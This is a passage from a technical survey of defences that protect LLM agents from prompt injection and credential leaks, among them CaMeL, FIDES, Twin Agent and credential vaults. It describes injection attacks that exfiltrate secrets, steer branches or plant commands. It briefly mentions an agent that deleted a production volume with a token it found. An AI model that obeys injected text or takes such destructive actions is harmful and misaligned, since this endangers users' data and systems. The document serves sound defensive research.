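PlanTwin therefore gives each item a disclosure budget. Revealing a file's kind uses 0.5 points, its role 2 and each link to another item 3. With a budget of 5 points, the gatekeeper could reveal an item's kind and role but would refuse to reveal a link, which would bring the total to 5.5. The attack shows why some limit is necessary, but not how much protection these particular point values give. A tight limit also reduces plan quality. Cutting all budgets to a quarter of their original size lowered the plan score from 0.801 to 0.513.

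### Restoring a secret in the wrong place

A model can misuse a password it has never seen, because the harness replaces placeholders with the real values. Suppose the undivided checkout agent also has a tool for sending web requests, and the delivery note contains an instruction to send the connection string to an outside address. The model writes a request that contains `[DB_PASSWORD_1]`. The harness finds the placeholder in its table, confirms that it is genuine and has the right type, and replaces it with `gull7pier`. The attacker receives the real password, even though it was never sent to the model provider.

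The harness is like Hardy's compiler, which used its own authority to write to a file the user had named. The injected request uses a genuine placeholder, so checking that the placeholder is genuine doesn't help. Restoration therefore needs a separate rule for each secret that states where its value may go. Xia and Park include no such rule in their list of checks for secrets.

This kind of attack doesn't require a web tool. To repair the mismatch, the divided agent's reasoning part could propose setting the checkout's password to `[DB_PASSWORD_2]`, and the executor would restore the real password when it wrote the setting. If the executor restored placeholders in every setting, injected text could lead the model to propose the same placeholder as the banner text for the shop's home page, where the password would then appear. A suitable rule would allow this password only in the password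 setting of services that use the orders database. The original repair, raising the connection limit, needs no password, so the harness should restore nothing for that task.

The agent's answer to the engineer is another place where secrets can be restored. *SurrogateShield* restores the original values in the response before the user reads it, which makes sense for a letter that must contain the customer's name. But the engineer doesn't need the database password to understand the diagnosis, and the chat window may keep a copy.

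Two commercial services, Daytona and Deno, add credentials at the network boundary and can restrict which hosts receive them. Daytona lets an administrator list the hosts that may receive each secret, and a request to any other host carries only the placeholder. Deno has a similar list for its isolated machines. Daytona's list is optional, and without one the service restores the secret for every host, including any that an attacker controls. Anyone with permission to edit the list can also redirect a secret without knowing its value, so the agent must not have that permission.

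Restricting a secret to a list of hosts is not always enough. GitHub is a legitimate destination for a GitHub token, but anyone can read a public issue there. If a service restored placeholders anywhere in a request, an injected agent could post an issue containing the token's placeholder and so publish the real token. Daytona blocks this attack by restoring values only in request headers, where programs normally put credentials. As a result, it does not support services that expect the credential in the request body.

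Even a precise rule limits only where the secret can be sent, so an agent could still use the password to log in to the permitted database and delete every order.

### Secrets that return in tool output

Once a tool has used a real password, its output may contain that password. The database might reject the login with an error message that quotes the whole connection string, and the harness would append that message to the context. The harness therefore has to filter every tool result before appending it, using the same table so that `gull7pier` becomes `[DB_PASSWORD_1]` again, not a new placeholder.

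Li and colleagues measured how often private terms leak when search results are not filtered. In a shopping task, a model built searches from earlier ones whose exact wording was private. When a filter masked only outgoing text, search results brought the private terms back to the remote model in 6.00% of trials with DeepSeek and 22.67% with MiniMax. Replacing whole fields and also filtering the results reduced this to 0.67% with both models. A version that filtered the results but preserved more of the surrounding text still exposed terms in 7.11% and 12.00% of trials, respectively, because its detector, a small local model, had to find the private words within each field and sometimes missed them.

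Daytona also replaces any real value in a response with its placeholder. So if a developer tests the restoration by sending a secret to a service that repeats whatever it receives, the reply always shows the placeholder, even when the restoration worked. Daytona advises calling the real service instead and checking whether it accepts the login.

Filtering the results is less reliable if the tool can transform the value. For example, a shell command can print a restored password in an encoded form. It is safer not to restore secrets into general-purpose shells. A dedicated database tool can instead take the password, log in and return only rows.

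A tool can also return a secret that isn't in the table, such as a new access token after a successful login. The harness then depends on its detectors to recognise the token, unless the tool marks which field of its output is secret. The developer of a login tool knows which field holds the token, so they can write the tool to pass the token to the harness separately and return only a placeholder to the model.

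## Passing information from the model that reads to the model that acts

A placeholder can hide hostile text from a model, just as it can hide a password. If the checkout agent's harness stored the log under a name and gave the model only that name, the delivery note could not inject instructions. But the model would also be unable to find out why the checkout is failing.

Several designs use two models. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, while a privileged model chooses the actions and never receives the raw text. The designs differ in what the quarantined model may pass to the privileged one. Many tasks are impossible unless some information passes, but passing everything would also pass any injection in the text.

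How much information has to pass between the models depends on the task. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contains. "Send my three latest emails to a colleague" is data-independent, because a model can plan both steps without reading the emails. "If one of them asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar" is data-dependent. The paper classifies the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, and finds that 5% of the office tasks are data-dependent, compared with 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks. The checkout repair is also data-dependent, because raising the connection limit fixes one possible fault but not a wrong password.

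### Variables the privileged model cannot read

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a design in which almost nothing crosses. Ordinary software, called the controller, sits between the two models and keeps untrusted text in numbered variables. To summarise an email, the system works as follows:

1. The privileged model requests the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
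2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller puts the summary on the user's screen.

The privileged model receives only the variable names, so an instruction hidden in the email cannot make it call a tool. The quarantined model may well follow the instruction, but it has no tools to carry it out. Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

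In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison describes a flaw that researchers at Google DeepMind found in the pattern. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model can't read the notes, so the quarantined model extracts the address. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then makes only the tool calls the user wanted, but sends the document to the attacker. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which formally defines several of these designs, also concludes that separating the models stops injected tool calls but not injected content in a value that the plan uses.

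Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. Text displayed to the user can also trick them, for example into pasting private data into a website.

Under this pattern, the quarantined model could read the log and diagnose the checkout fault, and the controller would show the diagnosis to the engineer. But the privileged model could not use the diagnosis to choose a repair.

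### A plan that runs as a program

Google DeepMind's CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request. A special interpreter then runs the program and calls the tools. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him of tomorrow's meeting. A simplified plan might be:

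```
message = get_last_email()
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", message)
send_email(to=address, subject="Tomorrow", body="We meet tomorrow.")
```

The first line fetches the email. The interpreter tags `message` with its source and who may read it. The second line gives the email to the quarantined model, here called `ask_reader`. Because `address` derives from `message`, the interpreter treats it as untrusted too, even if it looks ordinary.

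The third line is the dangerous one. Before running it, the interpreter passes the proposed call, its arguments and their tags to a policy, which returns either "allow" or "deny" (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). A policy might permit an email only if the recipient is on a list of people the user trusts. If an attacker has replaced Bob's address with an unknown one, the interpreter can refuse the call or ask the user. The subject and body don't need this check because they come from the plan.

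No untrusted text returns to the privileged model while the plan runs, but untrusted values do flow into later tool calls. CaMeL prevents these values from adding calls to the plan and lets them go only where the policies allow. The design also helps privacy because the company that hosts the privileged model never receives the emails, and a small model on the user's own machine may be good enough for the quarantined model's easier task.

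CaMeL can do some data-dependent tasks because its programs can contain conditions. The shop's plan could raise the connection limit if the quarantined model reports that the service has reached it, and alert the engineer if the model reports a rejected password. An attacker who controls the report then chooses which branch runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and applies it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Policies help less there because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, also permits branch steering, because its definition of a secure run only requires the agents to stay within the plan.

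The tracking can also have gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports two in CaMeL. In a simplified version of the first, a program sets `rich` to true, changes it to false if an account balance is low, and then sends an email if `rich` is true. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the program makes the change. When the balance is high, the program skips that step, so `rich` keeps its public tag and the email reveals that the balance is high.

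The second gap is the retry loop, which the tracking does not cover. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each new attempt can reveal one bit, and enough attempts can reveal the whole secret. Both leaks need a rather unusual plan, and an attacker who controls only the data does not write the plan. They probably matter more as evidence that CaMeL's guarantee is incomplete than as everyday attacks.

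Garby and colleagues' alternative is a small programming language that labels every value, with computer-checked proofs that its tracking is sound. They tested an agent written in it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its checks always on, the agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. CaMeL completed half as many tasks with its checks on. Somebody also has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, and Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can.

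### Labels in FIDES

Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, built FIDES, a system that also tracks where data came from. Its privileged model chooses one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does, instead of writing the whole plan in advance.

Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If a value *z* combines *x* and *y*, it is trusted only if both of them are, and its permitted readers are

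readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ann, Ben and Cleo may read one document, and Ben, Cleo and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both. A policy can require that nothing untrusted influenced the decision to make a consequential call, and that everyone who receives the data may read it.

These rules would soon leave an ordinary agent unable to act, because one untrusted email makes its entire context untrusted. FIDES therefore shows the privileged model only the parts of a tool result that would leave the context's label unchanged, and hides the rest in variables. In a list of bank transactions, the model might see the dates and amounts but only a variable name in place of each subject line, because a stranger could have written it.

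For the meeting task, the privileged model sends the quarantined model a yes-or-no question about whether any email requests a meeting, and reads the answer. If the answer is yes, the privileged model has the quarantined model put the details into a second variable and passes that variable, unread, to the calendar tool. FIDES adds each answer's type to its label and ranks types by how much information they can carry, so the policy can allow a yes or no from an untrusted source but block free text. An injected email could create a false meeting or hide a real one, but it couldn't give the privileged model a different task.

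The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but without these restricted answers. By their count, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes with the checks on, but the researchers examined and rejected them. They did not count attacks that only alter a text, so the count of zero does not mean that every message was accurate.

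The checks prevented much legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered part of the loss in three of the four groups. Many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids. The policy rarely interfered with the travel tasks, but GPT-4o did worse on them because it mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

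FIDES controls where data goes but not what an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. If an agent sends a harmless message only when a balance is high, the recipient learns something about the balance. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would effectively mean forbidding every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything secret.

### Numbers, booleans and fixed choices

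*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) bases its design on restricted answers. The quarantined model may send the privileged model whole numbers, decimals, booleans (true or false) and choices from a list that the developer wrote in advance. It can send several at once in a fixed format, which the paper calls a handoff. Free text can pass only inside a variable that the privileged model can't read. None of the permitted types can express an instruction in words, so the privileged model never receives one. The design also caps the length of lists, since a long enough list of numbers could spell out a text.

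The evaluation used three agents built for tasks that the original Dual LLM pattern can't handle, and compared each with an undefended version. Utility is the share of tasks an agent completes when it isn't under attack, and attack success is the share of attacks that achieve their goal.

| Agent and model | What crosses | Utility, undefended → defended | Attack success, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|---|
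| Shopping, GPT-4o | Two scores for each review | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Calendar, GPT-4o | A list of time slots | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | The kind of bug and its likely locations | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

The shopping agent searches a simulated site of about 1.2 million products for one that matches a request. In the attack, a customer review contains a false alert that the product is a banned substance. The quarantined model scores each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is, and the privileged model uses the median scores. The restriction on types stops the alert from reaching the privileged model, and using the median keeps one dishonest review from changing the result much.

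The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email. Its quarantined model converts the other person's messages into a list of one-hour slots, and the privileged model compares those slots with the user's calendar. If an attacker's message asks for the whole calendar, including private event descriptions, the request never reaches the privileged model. However, the agent also copies the meeting's description into the calendar from a variable that the privileged model hasn't read. If the privileged model later reads that entry as trusted data, it will be exposed to the attacker's text, so the calendar would need to keep such text labeled as untrusted.

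Bug fixing needs the most information. The tasks are 180 real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark in which agents repair open-source software. The quarantined model reads the report, explores the code and fills in a form with the kind of bug (one of 52), the expected size of the repair, and a list of suspicious regions. Each region has a file number, first and last line numbers, and one of eight roles, such as "suspected source". Another model, which receives only the form and a clean copy of the code, writes three repair plans. A quarantined judge that has read the report returns the number of the best plan, and the privileged model carries it out.

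This agent succeeded about a third less often, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to real bug reports containing explanations that don't fit on a form. Designing the form also took considerable trial and error. For the checkout, the form could be short, with one of eight causes and a proposed connection limit, but it would fail when a fault's cause wasn't on the list.

### Measuring the channel in bits

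One way to compare these designs is by how much information can cross. If a channel allows *k* different messages, its capacity is log₂ *k* bits. A boolean carries one bit, and a choice among eight causes carries three. A 100-character string drawn from the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard carries 100 × log₂ 95, or about 657 bits.

| What crosses | Possible messages | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
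| A variable the privileged model can't read | 1 | 0 bits |
| A boolean | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of eight causes | 8 | 3 bits |
| Two scores from 0 to 10 | 121 | 6.9 bits |
| One of 52 kinds of bug | 52 | 5.7 bits |
| One code region (1,000 files of 1,000 lines, eight roles) | 8 billion | 32.9 bits |
| A hint of 100 characters | 95¹⁰⁰ | 657 bits |
| A hint of 200 characters | 95²⁰⁰ | 1,314 bits |

These figures are per message, so a model that asks 100 yes-or-no questions can receive up to 100 bits. An unreadable variable passes zero bits to the privileged model, but its contents still reach the tools, as Bob's replaced address did.

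Capacity in bits is also an incomplete measure of danger. Twenty code regions carry about 658 bits, slightly more than a 100-character hint, but the privileged model receives them as places to look in the code. The shell command `rm -rf *` takes only eight characters, or 53 bits, and deletes everything in the current folder except hidden files. A message's effect depends on how the receiving model interprets it, and free text allows the widest range of interpretations.

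### Short hints

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) lets free text pass from the model that reads to the model that acts, but limits its length. The Explore Agent reads untrusted data but cannot take privileged actions. The Safe Agent takes those actions, and the Explore Agent can send it only hints of at most 100 or 200 characters, depending on the task. The Explore Agent also receives the Safe Agent's history, so each hint only has to supply the information the Safe Agent is missing for its next step.

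Two further measures back up the length limit. A detector, also a prompted language model, checks each hint for injections, and the Safe Agent's instructions include a warning that hints are untrusted. The design depends on the assumption that attackers will struggle to write a text short enough to fit, innocent enough to pass the detector and persuasive enough to mislead a strong model. Hu and colleagues offer evidence for this but no formal guarantee.

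| Benchmark | Model | Design | Utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with injections | GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | | Two models, no communication | 0% | 0% |
| | | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| | | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 95.0% | 10.0% |
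| | | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Undefended | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| | | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

The first benchmark has 232 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, and each bug report contains an order to delete a file or write a secret code to a new one. Without hints, the privileged model had the code but not the report, and it fixed no bugs. With hints of 100 characters per step, it did as well as the undefended agent. Jacob and colleagues' form lowered their agent's score by 23 percentage points with the same model. The comparison is rough because they used a different selection of these bugs and a different base agent, but free text seems to preserve much of what a form loses.

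On AgentDojo, Twin Agent completed only one more of the 97 tasks than the undefended agent, and on the Slack tasks it did worse, completing 66.7% against 90.5%. To save computation, the researchers let CaMeL try each plan only three times instead of ten, which they say lowered its utility from about 35%. Even at 35%, CaMeL would be well behind Twin Agent, but its zero attack success rate follows largely from its structure, while Twin Agent's near-zero rate was measured against one standard attack. The DecodingTrust-Agent figures come from 60 customer-service and finance tasks, so an attack success rate of 3.3% means two successful attacks.

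Hu and colleagues also tested the bug-fixing agent with attacks tailored to its design. They first had a language model refine hostile hints over 100 rounds, ten times for each of the two goals. None of the 20 hints made the Safe Agent take the harmful action in its next step. They then inserted into the bug report an instruction to copy one of these hints word for word, which the Explore Agent did every time. When they ran the tasks to the end, a hostile hint passed the detector at least once in 57 of the 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent eventually took the harmful action in 11 of the 232 (4.7%).

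The researchers reran those 11 tasks five times each without another success and concluded that the failures were largely random. But at 4.7% per attempt, an attacker who files 50 such reports has about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. An attack that optimised its hints over many steps might succeed more often, but the researchers ruled out that approach on grounds of cost.

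Longer hints improved the agent's work but also made attacks more successful, so developers can adjust the limit to balance the two. With a limit of 50 or 100 characters, a task cost about twice as much as with the undefended agent.

The bug-fixing test also favours the Safe Agent because it can read the code, which the test treats as trusted, and so can often check whether a hint is true. In the checkout case, much of the evidence is in the untrusted log. The hint "Payment check causes the failures; disable it and restart" is 57 characters long and reads like an ordinary diagnosis. A Safe Agent that can't open the log would have to judge the hint from the configuration and any other trusted data it has.

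### Six patterns for agents with narrower tasks

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current models. They recommend giving up some generality so that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text cannot trigger a consequential action. Twin Agent does not meet this standard, because a hostile hint that persuades the Safe Agent can trigger one.

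Two of their six patterns are the Dual LLM pattern and "code-then-execute", the approach CaMeL takes. The other four are simpler:

- **Action selector:** The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results. A customer-service bot might only link to the last order or to the password settings.
- **Plan-then-execute:** The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data. If the user asks it to email today's schedule to the boss, a hostile calendar entry can change the text of the email but can't add another call.
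- **Map-reduce:** A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as whether a file is an invoice. A hostile file can misrepresent itself but can't affect how the system reads the others. Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent treats reviews in much the same way.
- **Context minimisation:** The harness removes the user's own prompt once the model has turned it into, say, a database query. A customer who slips an order for a large discount into a question about car prices then can't influence the reply.

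An action selector receives no information back from the data, so it suits requests where the user already knows what to do. The engineer at the shop could use one to restart a service but not to find out why it failed.

### False values in the correct form

Restricting the form of a message does not ensure that its content is true. In each of the five main designs, an attacker who takes over the quarantined model can still make it report the wrong address, meeting time or line of code. Jacob and colleagues say that their method does not prevent this kind of deception, which they consider distinct from prompt injection. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. A policy that required trusted arguments would block the empty summary, but it would also block every accurate summary of an untrusted email.

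The developer can reduce the problem by asking the quarantined model for less information. The checkout's new connection limit, for example, need not come from the log. An ordinary program can read from the database how many connections the service uses and calculate a limit from that, so the quarantined model only has to return the cause. When values must come from untrusted text, the developer can collect them from several sources and take the median, as the shopping agent does. This works unless the attacker writes more than half of the reviews.

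A designer can judge the risk by assuming that the attacker chooses the message and working out what the worst permitted one would do. If the eight causes include a reached connection limit and a rejected password, the worst result might be an unnecessary restart or a false alarm for the engineer. If they also include a faulty payment check, which the agent repairs by switching the check off, the customer who wrote the delivery note could get the check switched off with a three-bit message.

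## Supplying credentials outside the model's reach

Even when little text reaches the model that acts, some part of the system must log in to the configuration service to raise the connection limit. In many systems, the agent itself does this. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) calls the credentials agents hold today "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets", meaning that any code on the machine can pick them up, copy them elsewhere and use them for far more than the task. A credential broker is a trusted program that holds the credentials for the agent and adds them to outgoing requests, so the agent can use a service without having its key.

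### One request through a broker

Suppose the observing part of the checkout agent needs the last hour of logs. The request goes through the broker as follows:

1. The agent names a connection, such as `shop-logs`, and supplies its query. The name is not secret and is useless without the broker.
2. The broker looks up its record for that connection, which gives the service's address and the place in a request where the service expects the credential. It checks that the agent may use the connection and that the request is going to the recorded address.
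3. The broker adds the credential and sends the request.
4. The logging service accepts the credential and returns the log lines, which the broker passes to the agent without the credential.

A broker can also give the caller a temporary substitute for the real credential. *AI Identity* (2026) describes vaults that either make the call themselves or return a short-lived token for a single call. An attacker could steal the token from the caller, but it would soon stop working.

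Redaction has to find a secret in text that already contains it, and one miss exposes the secret. A broker avoids this risk by keeping the key out of the text, and it also keeps keys out of the agent's configuration. In Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub*, for example, the file that defines an agent contains the address of GitHub's MCP server but no token, so a team can share the file safely.

This protects only the credentials that the agent uses. The database password in the checkout log belongs to the checkout service, and the broker would return it with the rest of the log, so the shop still needs a filter after step 4. Agents that read code will often encounter secrets like this. Kenney and colleagues cite a count by GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection, of nearly 23.8 million hard-coded secrets in public GitHub commits made during 2024, though the count doesn't show how many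 still worked.

### Why Anthropic moved the harness out of the container

In April 2026, Anthropic released Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the first design used a single container (an isolated environment for running software) to hold the harness, the session record and the sandbox where Claude runs code. If the container failed, the session was lost. Engineers also struggled to debug stuck sessions, because inspecting the container could mean opening a shell where a customer's data was held.

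The shared container was also a security problem because it held both the credentials and the code that Claude wrote. A prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment variables (named settings that programs on a machine can read). An attacker could then use the tokens stored there to start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

Anthropic moved the harness and the session record out of the sandbox. The harness now calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending it a command and receiving text back. If a sandbox crashes, a new one can replace it. The harness can also query the model before any sandbox exists, which cut the median wait for the first output by about 60%.

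Two methods keep credentials away from the code in the sandbox:

- **Binding a credential to a resource.** For Git, the service uses a repository's access token to copy the repository into the sandbox and sets up the connection back to the server. The agent can then fetch and upload changes without handling the token.
- **Keeping a credential in a vault.** For MCP tools, the service stores tokens in a vault outside the sandbox. Claude's tool call goes to a proxy along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential and calls the outside service. The harness never receives the credential either.

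The Git method, as described, may still expose the token, because Git often stores tokens in a settings file that any code in the sandbox could read. *Managed Agents*, a guide to the service's environments, describes a stricter arrangement in which a proxy adds the token after the request leaves the sandbox.

The checkout agent could use both methods. If the shop keeps its configuration in Git, the executor could use a token bound to that one repository, and the observing part could use a credential for the logging service that is kept in a vault.

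Anthropic considered giving the sandbox narrower tokens instead but did not want to rely on them. Limiting a token means assuming what Claude can't do with it, and Anthropic expects such assumptions to fail as models improve. This is a good reason to keep even a weak token out of the sandbox, but it doesn't justify putting a powerful one in the vault, where an attacker may still be able to use it.

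### Adding the key at the network boundary

Many command-line programs don't use MCP and instead read a key from an environment variable. For these, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a variable that contains only a placeholder. The real key replaces it when a request leaves the sandbox for an approved domain, as with Daytona's placeholders. OpenAI has an equivalent for its hosted sandboxes, and Schmid's *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (2026) describes one for Google's Gemini API. GitHub's command-line program won't run without a token, so the agent gives it the word "dummy", and a proxy puts the real token into the request.

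Vercel, a cloud hosting company, offers a similar proxy. According to *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (Ubl and Arora, 2026), the headers this proxy adds overwrite any headers of the same name set by the sandboxed code. Otherwise, a prompt injection could make the agent log in to an approved site with the attacker's key and save the shop's data in the attacker's account.

The protection this gives depends on the settings. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* recommends a list of allowed hosts for each secret but also permits an unrestricted setting, where only the sandbox's general network policy limits where the secret can go. By default, the proxy substitutes the secret in both the headers and the body of a request. Substituting it only in the headers, as Daytona does, is safer.

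The method also fails with some programs. A program that checks the format of its key when it starts may reject the placeholder. One that uses the key to compute a signature, as Amazon's cloud services require, will produce an invalid signature from the placeholder. The checkout database might have a similar problem, since many databases require a client to compute a proof from the password instead of sending it. The shop would then need a separate tool outside the sandbox to log in and return the rows.

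Anthropic's proxy substitutes secrets only in outgoing requests, so if a program in the sandbox exchanges its stored secret for a temporary session token, the new token arrives in readable form. Anthropic advises customers to make the exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault. Docker's *Manage credentials* warns of the same weakness in an optional setting that sends a service's real token response into the sandbox.

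### Tests from inside the sandbox

Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* reports the security company's tests of the service in April 2026. The testers created an agent allowed to contact only GitHub's API, then tried to get around the proxy. With the proxy settings removed, the sandbox could not look up any internet address. Direct connections to public addresses timed out, as did attempts to reach the cloud provider's internal service for machine credentials. Each sandbox has its own proxy token, which the proxy rejected when the testers used it from another sandbox.

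Any process in the sandbox could read the proxy token, which listed every host the agent could contact. Besides GitHub, the list had six hosts that the testers had not configured, including the error-tracking service Sentry. An attacker could use the list to choose where to send stolen data. Sentry collects error reports for many companies, so an attacker with an account there might be able to receive data through it.

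Pluto Security considers the vault the service's strongest protection, but the attacks it reports targeted the sandbox and its network, not the vault. The testers also confirmed that the agent could read environment variables, mounted files and its own instructions, so the vault does not protect a real key stored in any of these places. At the time, a new agent had all eight built-in tools, ran them without asking permission and had unrestricted internet access, so a developer who stored every key correctly could still lose data through the default settings.

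### The evaluation of Corvic Security Vault

Kenney and colleagues tested their own company's vault on 27 September 2026. In this product, the code an agent runs receives only the names of connections, and the vault adds the credentials as request headers. The paper sets out four properties:

- The code cannot read the credential from its environment, its own request headers or the usual places on disk.
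- The vault attaches the credential only to requests to the connection's configured address.
- The sandbox has no cloud identity of its own that could replace the vault's credentials.
- Administrators manage each connection centrally, and code receives information about it but never the secret.

The researchers ran two experiments, each with one connection, and recorded the expected result of every probe beforehand. The positive control was a request to GitHub that required a login. It succeeded even though the code had supplied no credential, so the vault must have added one. For the negative controls, the code contacted three services that send back whatever they receive, and none of the replies contained a credential. The code also called OpenAI's API, which returned a missing-authentication error.

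Both kinds of control are necessary. A sandbox with no network connection would leak nothing to the three services, and a vault that attached its key to every request would pass the GitHub test.

Other probes searched 20 environment variables and 12 common file locations and found no credential. Two addresses where cloud machines normally obtain credentials did not respond. All 16 probes, which fall into seven groups, gave the expected result. No group is devoted to the fourth property, so the evidence mainly concerns the first three.

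One connection, to the economic data service FRED, failed to authenticate because FRED requires the key as a parameter in the web address and the vault's record put it in a header. No credential leaked. Kenney and colleagues scored whether a connection worked separately from its security, so that a failure like this would count as neither a security pass nor a security failure. A service that requires the key in the web address would apparently not work with Anthropic's placeholders either, since the proxy substitutes them only in headers and bodies.

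If a wrong record of this kind stopped the checkout agent's connection to the configuration service from authenticating during an outage, the model might wrongly treat that failure as part of the original fault. The shop should test each connection during setup, especially because Anthropic's vault does not check a credential until a session uses it.

The evaluation is weak evidence about vaults in general. The researchers tested their own employer's product in their own account, with 16 probes and only one working connection. They did not test an attack through a compromised destination, or redirects, in which a server at the approved address sends the request on to another address and a careless proxy might send the key with it. They say the most valuable next step would be to run an established prompt-injection benchmark against an agent that uses the vault.

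### Misusing a permitted connection

An agent compromised by prompt injection can still ask the broker to use a key it cannot read. To estimate how much of this and other risks remains, Kenney and colleagues rated the likelihood and impact of eight threats from 1 to 5, with and without the vault, and multiplied the two ratings.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
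| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found where the code runs | 20 | 4 |
| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

The scores are expert judgements that only rank the threats, so a fall from 25 to 12 doesn't mean that injection is half as likely or half as harmful. The fall from 20 to 15 for an over-privileged connector could be a single step on one of the two scales, for example from 4 × 5 to 3 × 5. The low score for pasted secrets assumes that people stop pasting them, which a vault makes easier but cannot enforce.

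The order of the remaining risks is still plausible. A vault does not change what a service lets a token do, so a token that could delete a database can still delete it through the vault. If PocketOS had kept its Railway token in a vault, the agent would not have found it in a file. But if the agent had been given a connection that used the same token, it could have deleted the volume just as quickly.

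Ubl and Arora likewise say that a proxy stops code from copying a secret but not from making unexpected calls with it. In one of their examples, which is similar to the checkout, an agent reads a log in which an attacker has planted a "diagnostic" command that uploads the machine's login key and cloud credentials. If those files aren't on the machine, the command fails. But the attacker could instead plant an instruction to switch off the payment check, which the agent could carry out through its ordinary connection to the configuration service.

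A broker can limit this misuse by refusing some requests. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a design for healthcare agents that keeps the credentials in a separate container beside each agent. An attacker who takes over the agent can send requests through that container but can't extract the credentials. The container also limits how often the agent can make requests, where it can send them and how large they can be. At the shop, a similar limit could allow one restart every ten minutes, but it would not stop a single request to disable the payment check.

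Narrower tools help more with that request. Ubl and Arora recommend giving a support agent a tool tied to one customer's records, because an injection could change a customer number that the model supplies. Similarly, the executor's connection should fix the service and the setting, so the model proposes only the new limit.

### Scope and lifetime of tokens

A token's scope is what it permits, and its lifetime is how long it works. Both limit the damage from a stolen token, but only scope limits what an injected agent can do through a broker during a task. A short lifetime doesn't help there because an agent can do damage within seconds, and the one at PocketOS took nine.

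A shorter token lifetime gives a thief less time to use a stolen token. If theft is equally likely at any point before the token expires, the thief can use it for half its lifetime on average. Anthropic notes that one kind of GitHub token lasts about eight hours, which would give a thief about four hours on average, compared with five minutes for a ten-minute token. The broker has to renew short-lived tokens when a task outlasts them, and it should stop renewing them once the task ends.

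Limiting what a credential permits is harder. OAuth, the usual standard for letting a program act for a user online, issues tokens that permit kinds of operation. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that this is too coarse for agents, because a task requires a particular operation on particular data. A token that permits changes to the checkout's configuration would let the agent raise the connection limit, but also disable the payment check. The paper proposes authorising the specific operation that the user's task implies.

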